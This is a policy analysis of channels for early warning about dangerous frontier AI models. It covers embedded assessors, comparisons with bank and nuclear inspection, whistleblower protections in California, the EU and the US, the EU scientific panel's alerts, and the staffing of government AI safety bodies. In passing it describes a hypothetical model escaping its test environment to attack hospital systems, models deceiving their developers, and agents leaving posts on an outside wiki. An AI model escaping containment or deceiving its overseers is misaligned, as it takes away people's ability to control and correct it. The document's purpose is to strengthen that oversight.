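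Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. There are similar doubts about Goodfire's position at OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but its assignment still looks more like contract research than an inspection.

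### Can an assessor warn a government?

None of the terms reported for either company requires assessors to warn a government or gives them a private channel for doing so. METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic is valuable, but officials would see the report only when the public does. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents, but that no standards yet exist for how they should report their findings.

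This is still an improvement on METR's early work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it ran its first pilots with developers under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Today's embedded team also works under binding confidentiality terms, and telling the AI Office about an unpublished finding might well breach them.

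The delay could be long. If an embedded assessor in the earlier example could call a regulator on 6 April, the day the engineer discovers that the model can escape, officials would learn of the problem 42 days before the release. If the assessor instead began a four-month assignment on 30 March, when internal use started, and reported publicly on the day it ended, officials would learn of the problem on 30 July, 73 days after the release. A six-week assignment would end on 11 May, before the release, but under terms like Transluce's the report couldn't include results on a model that the company was using only internally.

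Even these dates allow no time for assessors to write their reports. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least 50 and 66 days after the report came out. Careful reviews take time, but assessors should be able to issue an urgent warning before they finish one.

Assessors can trigger an official warning indirectly. From January 2027, if they tell the developer about a dangerous deception, the developer may have grounds for the "reasonable belief" that starts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, depending on how it reads the law. The AI Office could also demand an assessor's unredacted findings from the developer if it needed them to judge compliance with the AI Act, but officials would have to know that there was something to request.

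Better contracts could fix much of this without new legislation. A developer could allow its assessors to report certain findings, such as the escape or theft of a model, to a named authority within a day or two, before any dispute over redactions. The authority would keep the details confidential, so the developer would have much less reason to object over trade secrets than it does when findings are published.

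### Assessors appointed by a public authority

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would stop AI companies from choosing their own assessors. Hungary proposed a publicly appointed Frontier AI Safety Team in October. In December, Transformer reported that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, the SAFE AI Act would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models.

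A government evaluator who found an escape on 6 April could report it the same day to people with the power to act. The company couldn't dismiss the evaluator, narrow the assignment or redact the message. Officials could also send the evaluator back with questions, which they can't do with a published report.

A European scheme would need a firmer legal basis than the AI Act now provides. The Commission's power to evaluate a general-purpose model covers technical access, but not working from the developer's offices or interviewing its staff. The leading developers also have most of their staff in the US, so a European team would probably need either the developers' consent or American help.

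The American draft is further from taking effect. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin before July 2028. CAISI's small budget is another concern, because government evaluators need to understand systems whose builders earn far more than officials do.

### How far the bank comparison holds

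Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the regulator sends people to work there and spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

Bank examiners and METR differ most in who receives their findings. Examiners report to the regulator, and the law keeps most of what they find confidential, while METR reports to the public and has no special duty to any authority. Public reports make it harder for a company to suppress a finding. But the bank model is better for early warning, because examiners can pass on a suspicion before they can prove it and before anyone has decided what can be made public.

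Bank examiners also work for an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can publish a criticism and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government responds. Banks pay for much of their supervision too, but through compulsory fees, and they don't choose their examiners.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their time. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell seems right about a general audit, though six people could follow one model fairly closely from training to release.

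There is good evidence that bank supervision reduces risk. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happened after the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisors chose not to move, and examinations fell sharply until the office could replace them. The study compared the lenders this office supervised with others that were under the same rules but had normal supervision. The lenders with fewer examinations grew faster, made riskier investments and failed more often.

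The move had nothing to do with how risky the lenders were, so it provides more convincing evidence than a simple comparison of closely and loosely supervised banks. The rise in risk-taking is stronger evidence than the failures, because a later collapse in oil prices hit the same region and may have caused some of them.

The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even when banks of the same size in another district do not. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched these banks with similar ones elsewhere and found that the banks with more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is some evidence, at least for a mature industry, against the worry developers often have that oversight will slow them down.

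Neither study tests what Anthropic and OpenAI have set up. The Texas examiners visited lenders rather than being stationed there, and the supervisors in both studies had legal powers. The results support paying closer attention to risky companies when somebody can act on the findings, but they provide little evidence about observers who can only publish.

Working closely with a bank can also weaken supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and watered down findings to reach consensus. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

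The report relied on interviews, so it can't show how much the supervisors' deference contributed to the crisis. But its account should worry anyone designing embedded assessments, because these supervisors deferred despite having public salaries and legal powers. An assessor who needs the company's goodwill to get the next assignment has more reason to defer. METR's freedom to criticise redactions openly partly protects against this. The protection would be stronger if assessors could also record disagreements within their own team, since Beim found that much of the watering down happened inside the supervisor's own organisation.

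### Rotation and access at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this risk by rotating inspectors. It stations resident inspectors, normally at least two, at each operating nuclear power plant, and has long limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years, which gives them time to learn how the plant works.

Seven years would be far too long in AI because the field changes so quickly. OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-3 seven years before METR's team arrived at Anthropic. Stays of one or two years would fit better, with staggered departures so that somebody always knows the company. OpenAI's assignments of six weeks to four months avoid long friendships but leave little time to learn what normal work looks like. Beim's employee suggests that even a short stay doesn't prevent deference.

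The commission's access rules are easier to apply to AI developers. They require plant operators to give inspectors free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The digital equivalent would let an assessor read logs and internal messages without first telling the team concerned. Anthropic's arrangement gives assessors access fairly close to this, while OpenAI's, which relies on approved lists of people and documents, is almost the opposite.

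Nuclear inspectors can check a plant against detailed licence conditions, and the equipment stays in place. An AI developer, by contrast, may change a model every few days, and nobody has agreed what a safe training run looks like. Even with clear rules, inspectors miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the steel lid on the reactor vessel. The plant had resident inspectors throughout the years the damage developed.

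Rotation would also be harder among AI developers. The commission has more than 50 sites, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each fears that an assessor will take its secrets to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed barring assessors from working at two developers at once and having employees watch them work. Government inspectors would face the same suspicion, but they could move between companies more easily, because federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison.

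## Warnings from employees, outside experts and affected companies

Embedded assessors work on terms the developer has agreed to. Employees often know as much as the assessors, and they can go to an authority without asking the company, though they may risk losing their jobs or shares, or being sued. Companies harmed by a model and outside experts can also give warnings without the developer's consent.

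### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a non-disclosure agreement because it forbids people to criticise the company even if they reveal nothing secret. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

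That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

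Since then, California has passed SB 53, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel, and the EU has extended its whistleblower protections to the AI Act. These changes limit what a developer can forbid by contract, but they don't ban either kind of agreement. For example, a developer can still forbid an engineer from showing test results to a competitor. SB 53 might not have helped Kokotajlo, because he wanted to be free to warn the public and the law protects only reports made to authorities or within the company.

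Employees can also find it hard to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself discourages the people who still work there.

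### California's protections

SB 53's whistleblower rules, published in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbid a frontier developer from using any policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The developer also can't punish the employee for reporting them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

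Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that this definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that courts may have to decide which. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law.

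Contractors have no protection under these rules unless a court treats them as employees. The bill originally covered them, but lawmakers removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious gap because developers often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety. It also affects outside assessors, who may see a danger firsthand without being employed by the company.

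Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who raised the concern every month on the investigation and brief officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the employee, which may not be difficult if the report concerns a test result that only a dozen people knew about.

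The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because an employee can win damages and legal fees, and can ask a court to block a dismissal while the case continues.

Engineers who report AI risks may have better protection in New York than in California. LawAI writes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees and applies to dangers to public health and safety, even if only one person could suffer significant harm.

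### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53 and the Labor Code) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees; other employees only when they report violations of the law | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
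| What they can report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Actual breaches of EU law and those very likely to occur |
| Which authorities they can tell | Attorney General or a federal authority; for violations, other government agencies too | National authorities and EU bodies |
| Going public | No explicit protection | Protection in some cases, such as imminent danger or a failure by authorities to act in time |
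| Burden of proof in court | Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have acted anyway | Once the employee shows a report and a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the company must justify its decision |

The directive deals with non-disclosure agreements more thoroughly than SB 53. People who report under its rules don't violate any restriction on disclosure, including those on trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the information was necessary to expose a breach. They can't sign these rights away, even in an arbitration clause. But they remain liable if they committed a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

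An outside assessor whose work falls under EU law could report a suspected breach of the AI Act despite a confidentiality agreement with the developer. This is an advantage over California's law, although most assessors now working inside developers are probably under American contracts.

The AI Office opened its own reporting tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

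For its first eight months, the whistleblower tool protected users almost entirely through confidentiality. The Commission warned users that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated over a report that broke a non-disclosure agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Some could still rely on older EU rules, such as those on product safety or data protection.

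Three staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which published the piece and helps insiders at AI companies find lawyers, calls the channel the first of its kind in the world and considers its confidentiality rules unusually strong for an EU body. AIWI advised the Commission on those rules, so its praise isn't fully independent, but it admits it can't verify how well they work in practice.

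The Commission hasn't published figures showing whether insiders use the AI Act tool. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even a few good reports about them each year would be a respectable result.

### One engineer with a lawful concern

In the earlier example, an engineer discovers on 6 April 2027 that a model can escape its test environment. Suppose managers investigate, decide that their safeguards are good enough, and confirm on 13 April that the release will go ahead on 18 May. They have followed the company's safety framework, and nothing has happened that the company must report in California. The engineer still thinks the safeguards are too weak. If the model escaped, it could disable hospital computers and perhaps kill 20 patients.

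If the engineer works in San Francisco, SB 53 doesn't protect a report about this danger, because the engineer expects 20 deaths and the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law would protect a report to the Attorney General if the engineer had reasonable cause to expect a toll above the threshold. As it is, the engineer would have to keep quiet or report without that protection. Nobody can estimate the toll of an escape that precisely, and LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people who aren't sure.

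Suppose the engineer does expect 60 deaths and counts as a covered employee. The Attorney General can receive the report but has no clear mandate to intervene when the developer hasn't broken a law. Cal OES, which receives developers' own incident reports, isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists for warnings about catastrophic risk. A federal agency is on the list, but LawAI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, and it doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority". So the engineer could report the risk without losing the job but still not reach anyone able to delay the release.

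A colleague in the company's Paris office has a better chance, because the EU directive sets no minimum number of deaths. It does require reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a breach, but weak safeguards might well breach the duty to reduce systemic risks under Article 55 of the AI Act. The directive also covers conduct that follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose. An employee in Paris could therefore report as a breach a concern that in California would count only as a disagreement with management.

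The Paris employee may not be protected before the model is released. Koivula and Koch say in their guide to the directive that it is unclear whether someone who reports a risk that arises only from internal deployment has protection. The employee could argue that a breach is "very likely to occur" because the company has set a release date. That argument seems good in April, but it would have been much weaker before the company planned a release.

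If the Paris employee uses the AI Office's tool on 13 April, 35 days before the release, the office should say by 3 May, with 15 days left, whether it is competent to handle the case. Feedback on what the office has done could come as late as mid-July, eight weeks after the release. These deadlines are for answering the whistleblower. The office could question the developer much sooner, but the deadlines do not require it to.

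The employee could also go public before the release and keep the directive's protection, but only with reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would be risky or pointless. Otherwise the employee must first report to an authority and give it time to act. How well this works depends on national law. Koivula and Koch write that every member state had formally adopted the directive by July 2025, but that the Commission had found weaknesses in several countries' versions, including their protection against retaliation.

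The engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool. AIWI points out that foreign employees may still value its confidentiality and expertise, but they don't get the EU's protection against retaliation. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators either, so the engineer would have to rely on staying anonymous. The engineer may also be able to go to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects whistleblowers who show that a company materially misled its shareholders, but a company doesn't mislead shareholders merely by having a badly safeguarded model.

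### The federal bill

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

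The last of these would help the San Francisco engineer most. As Legal 500 describes the bill, the engineer would have to reasonably believe that managers had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, but would not have to predict more than 50 deaths.

The bill has support from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Grassley, the bill's Republican sponsor, says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from speaking to the federal government, including Congress. In late September 2026 he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce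 it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The EU also gives outside experts a formal way to warn regulators. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. Panel members can't be employed by an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The text published by activeMind.legal requires the alert to name a contact at the developer and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it has gathered on its own initiative.

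The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members start preparing an alert at any time, but requires a majority of the panel to approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, require corrective measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start only when it receives them.

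Two weeks is fast compared with most of the AI Act's procedures. The harder part is finding out about a danger. The panel has no access of its own to developers' internal systems, and a member needs the backing of at least a third of the panel to ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel can hold hearings, but it must publish who took part and what it concluded, so a nervous employee is unlikely to testify.

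The rule about naming the developer can also delay alerts. For instance, the panel could not have completed an alert about the Hugging Face hack until OpenAI came forward, five days after the public learned of the hack.

The panel doesn't appear to have sent any alerts so far. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview from July, mentions none, and neither does the Commission's page on the panel. But the rules don't explicitly require anyone to announce an alert, so the AI Office could have received one without the public knowing.

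### Companies that a model harms

If a model breaks into a company's systems, that company can report what it saw without help from anyone at the developer. The report usually comes too late to protect the company, but it may warn others. Hugging Face, for example, reported to law enforcement and the public.

The AI Office has no channel designed for outside victims, such as a hospital attacked by a stray model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the whistleblower tool with two other routes. One lets companies that build products on a developer's model complain about that developer. The other takes complaints about certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model, but not about breaches of the duties that apply to models themselves. The hospital might have no business with the developer, in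 which case none of the three routes would fit. It could still write to the AI Office, but it would have to find out for itself whom to contact.

Companies that build on a model can see how it behaves in daily use. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them for a signed form, their contact details and enough evidence to assess the complaint. PPC Land points out that the developer can gain access to the file when defending itself. A small company would hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on. The channel covers only models already on the EU market, so it can't give warning before a release.

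California and New York let the public report critical safety incidents, but this is of limited use to victims because the narrow definition of such an incident also applies to public reports.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up a separate channel for software flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it in June, and it opened on 14 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and that open-source software providers take part.

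Gold Eagle works within VINCE, a platform that CISA already used to coordinate reports of software flaws, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Someone reports a flaw, officials help check it and decide how urgent it is, and the organisations involved work on a fix. By its launch, the clearinghouse had begun taking in and ranking flaws from several industries, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

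This can protect people from a dangerous model without restricting it. Officials might also notice a sudden rise in serious flaws reported by one developer and guess that it has a much more capable model. They could only guess, because Gold Eagle collects reports about software, not about the models that found the flaws. An engineer worried that a model deceives its developers would have no software flaw to submit.

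According to NDTV, CAISI was not among the agencies named as participants in Gold Eagle, though it might be able to connect the flaws to a particular model's abilities. Reporting is voluntary, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes other new federal, state and private initiatives that companies can choose among, so Gold Eagle may receive reports of only some of the flaws that AI models find.

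### Partial and mistaken claims

Developers can reasonably object that reports from insiders and outsiders are often partial or wrong. An engineer may know about a worrying test result but not that another team fixed the problem the same week. A former employee may hold a grudge, and a business customer may be trying to get a better contract. Some warnings are too general to check. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The thread added to the pressure on lawmakers, but a regulator can't use such a general forecast to decide which documents to request.

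Testing institutes and embedded assessors check some of what developers choose to say, so supporters of these channels go too far when they reply that nothing else does. But the institutes and assessors look at what the developer has agreed to show them. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki because the agents had left posts there. A model that stays inside the company may leave no traces outside it, and an employee may be the only person who knows about a problem and is willing to report it.

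Mistaken reports do less harm when officials treat a report as a reason to ask questions. The AI Office can send the developer a formal request, and a developer that has already fixed the problem can prove it, so a mistaken report only takes up some time on both sides. A single anonymous account should rarely be enough to stop a release, because a mistake there could cost the developer a great deal of money. The EU directive also discourages malicious reports by requiring penalties for people who knowingly report false information, while protecting those who made an honest mistake on reasonable grounds.

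A financial regulator can evidently get good cases out of tips of mixed quality. Koivula and Koch write that the SEC's whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. But the SEC pays for successful tips, which the AI Office doesn't, and it can punish a fraud years later. An AI regulator that wants early warning has to pick out the good report within weeks. Three people receive everything that comes through the AI Office's tool, so a rush of weak reports after a public scandal could delay an important one.

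## Staff who move between developers and government

Someone who has worked at a developer can more easily pick out the serious reports among many, because they know roughly what does and doesn't go wrong in ordinary training. Public bodies like to hire such people, and developers also hire officials. Economists call this exchange of staff between an industry and its overseers the revolving door.

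### What a former insider brings

A former employee knows how developers train and test their models, including steps that rarely appear in public documents. For instance, Anthropic ran a 24-hour safety review before its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. An official who had never worked at a developer might ask for "the safety assessment" and receive the report published at release, while one who had taken part in a similar review would ask what the team found in those 24 hours, which tests it dropped for lack of time, and what staff learned from using the model afterwards.

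This background is most valuable to a body that sees little of how companies make their models. AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI, however, claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true, since a company can explain its approach without revealing the details. People who have trained a frontier model can fill in some of those details from experience, and they know former colleagues who will talk to them.

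Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law usually bar staff who join government from sharing their old employer's secrets. A former OpenAI engineer can tell new colleagues at the AI Office that developers save snapshots of a model during training and that officials should ask for them, but not what one particular snapshot did last March. Even a question can cause trouble if only someone who had read the company's internal files would think to ask it. Officials can reduce this risk by sending the same question to every developer. If the engineer knows of a danger that the company is hiding, whistleblower law is the proper route, and the EU directive covers former staff.

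Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Paul Christiano, the best-known technical expert at CAISI, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, more than a year before the company released ChatGPT. Knowing which questions to ask probably stays useful longer than knowing any particular training method.

Some work doesn't require experience at a developer. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The New York Times reports that the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. People can learn to attack a finished model anywhere, but it is harder to learn from outside a company how it decides that a model is ready for internal use.

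### Staff and money at the three bodies

In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024), Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that the British and American institutes had made experience at frontier AI companies one of their main measures of success in hiring. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of such experience between them. After more than 100 days, the AI Office had not appointed a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

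Much of the comparison below comes from two Transformer articles, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes autumn 2025, and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026. The British pay figures come from the AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

| | AI Office | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
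| Total staff | More than 140 (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | Probably about 80 or fewer |
| Technical staff | Most of a safety unit of about 40, plus specialists in other units | More than 100 | Unclear |
| Budget | €46.5 million ($55 million) at the start | £66 million (about $88 million) a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers | Federal scales, up to about $200,000 for most staff |
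| Nationality | EU citizens, with rare exceptions | Almost any for many technical roles | US citizens, with few exceptions |
| Hiring time | Several months | Six stages, then security clearance | About 100 days on average across the federal government in 2023 |
| Known hires from developers | Simon Möller (Google) | Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind), Jade Leung (OpenAI) | Paul Christiano (OpenAI), Collin Burns (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

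The New York Times reports that AISI has "roughly 100 employees", which can't be the total if the institute had 250 a year earlier and hasn't shrunk. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff, of whom AISI says it has more than 100. The estimate for CAISI is based on Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many people.

Even counting half of the loan, CAISI's budget is only about a sixth of AISI's. AISI can also plan further ahead. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That would last more than three years at its present rate of spending. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though it may spread the money over a longer period.

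American lawmakers have tried to narrow the gap. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. Some lawmakers wanted more funding, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. An earlier draft of a different bill would have authorised $100 million.

Funding seems to affect how much government testers find. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published test report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's reports for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because CAISI does some testing in classified settings and developers couldn't publish those findings. Still, CAISI has a reputation for having some of the best technical staff in Washington, so a shortage of people and computing power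 more likely explains the gap than a shortage of skill.

### How many people work in the EU's safety unit

The safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3, supervises the most advanced models. Published counts of its staff in 2026 differ slightly.

- Between April and July, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported the reply.
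- On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure of 36.
- On 1 August the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, gave 37 officials.

The last two counts are four days apart, and a single new arrival would explain the difference. Virkkunen's higher figure may include people the journalists left out, such as trainees or experts on loan from national governments, or a few people may have left in the meantime. "About 40" fairly describes the unit's size on the day it gained its powers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter had asked for 100.

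The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, filled in. Matthieu Delescluse, its permanent head since January 2026, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience. He has worked on telecoms policy and research funding but has no direct experience of AI safety. Möller, who came from Google in Zurich, leads on AI safety under him. This may be a sensible division of labour, since a regulator's first big cases depend as much on procedure as on technical knowledge.

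The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The safety unit must share these with the unit for regulation and compliance, and some are for lawyers and paralegals. Even if the safety unit got all of them, it would have about 80 people.

### Pay, passports and waiting

Technical staff at leading developers can easily earn seven figures a year, and none of the three bodies pays nearly as much. AISI has stretched the civil service rules furthest. The top grade in its advertisement offers an ordinary salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The total of £145,000 is still perhaps a fifth of a million-dollar package. According to The New York Times, many at AISI have turned down far higher pay to do what some of them call a "tour of duty".

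That phrase suggests they expect to leave again. Short stays bring in people with recent experience, but the institute has to keep replacing them and loses some knowledge of how it tests models each time one leaves. EU contracts for the new posts can be extended up to six years but initially run for only one, which may deter specialists who would have to move to Brussels. Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain argued in tportal's article that the AI Office needs secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

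The AI Office probably loses more candidates to nationality rules than to pay. Most people who have worked at a frontier developer live in the US or the UK, and many are not EU citizens. Since Brexit, a British researcher at Google DeepMind in London cannot apply for an ordinary post in the AI Office without also being a citizen of an EU country. Transformer reports that the Commission also informally tries to balance its staff among the 27 member states, which narrows the choice further.

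EU rules let institutions employ non-Europeans under certain conditions, but the Commission's attempt to do so in 2023 failed. It chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist, as its chief competition economist. According to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, she withdrew after critics, including President Macron, objected to a non-European in the post. The Commission later said it would prefer a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. It had received dozens of applications by December 2024 but had still not filled the post the following autumn.

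The office hires slowly and has lost candidates who took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. Its new contract posts require both an application and an EU aptitude test. AISI's formal hiring process isn't especially quick either. Candidates submit a written application, have four interviews and complete a work test, then go through security vetting, for which they are normally expected to have lived in the UK for five years. But AISI can consider people of almost any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders kept it free of much ordinary civil service procedure.

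The difference shows in staff moves between the European bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the AI Office, but Transformer found from public LinkedIn profiles that at least two people went the other way in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. When an official moves from Brussels to London, public authorities as a whole lose no staff and the two bodies may cooperate more easily, but the official leaves the body that has the power to fine developers.

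### CAISI's changes of director

CAISI has had the opposite problem. It found a director with recent experience at two developers and lost him within days.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The month before, the White House had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons.

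The department's account is milder. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the formalities of joining. The accounts agree on what happened and differ mainly on why. In its reported explanation, the department did not mention a conflict of interest. If officials had been worried about one, they could have temporarily kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, which is the usual federal remedy.

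Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody gave a reason, while a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In August, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department, citing public reporting that the White House had ousted both men and asking for the specific justification in each case by 1 September. The evidence of an ousting is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. In October, Fall became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

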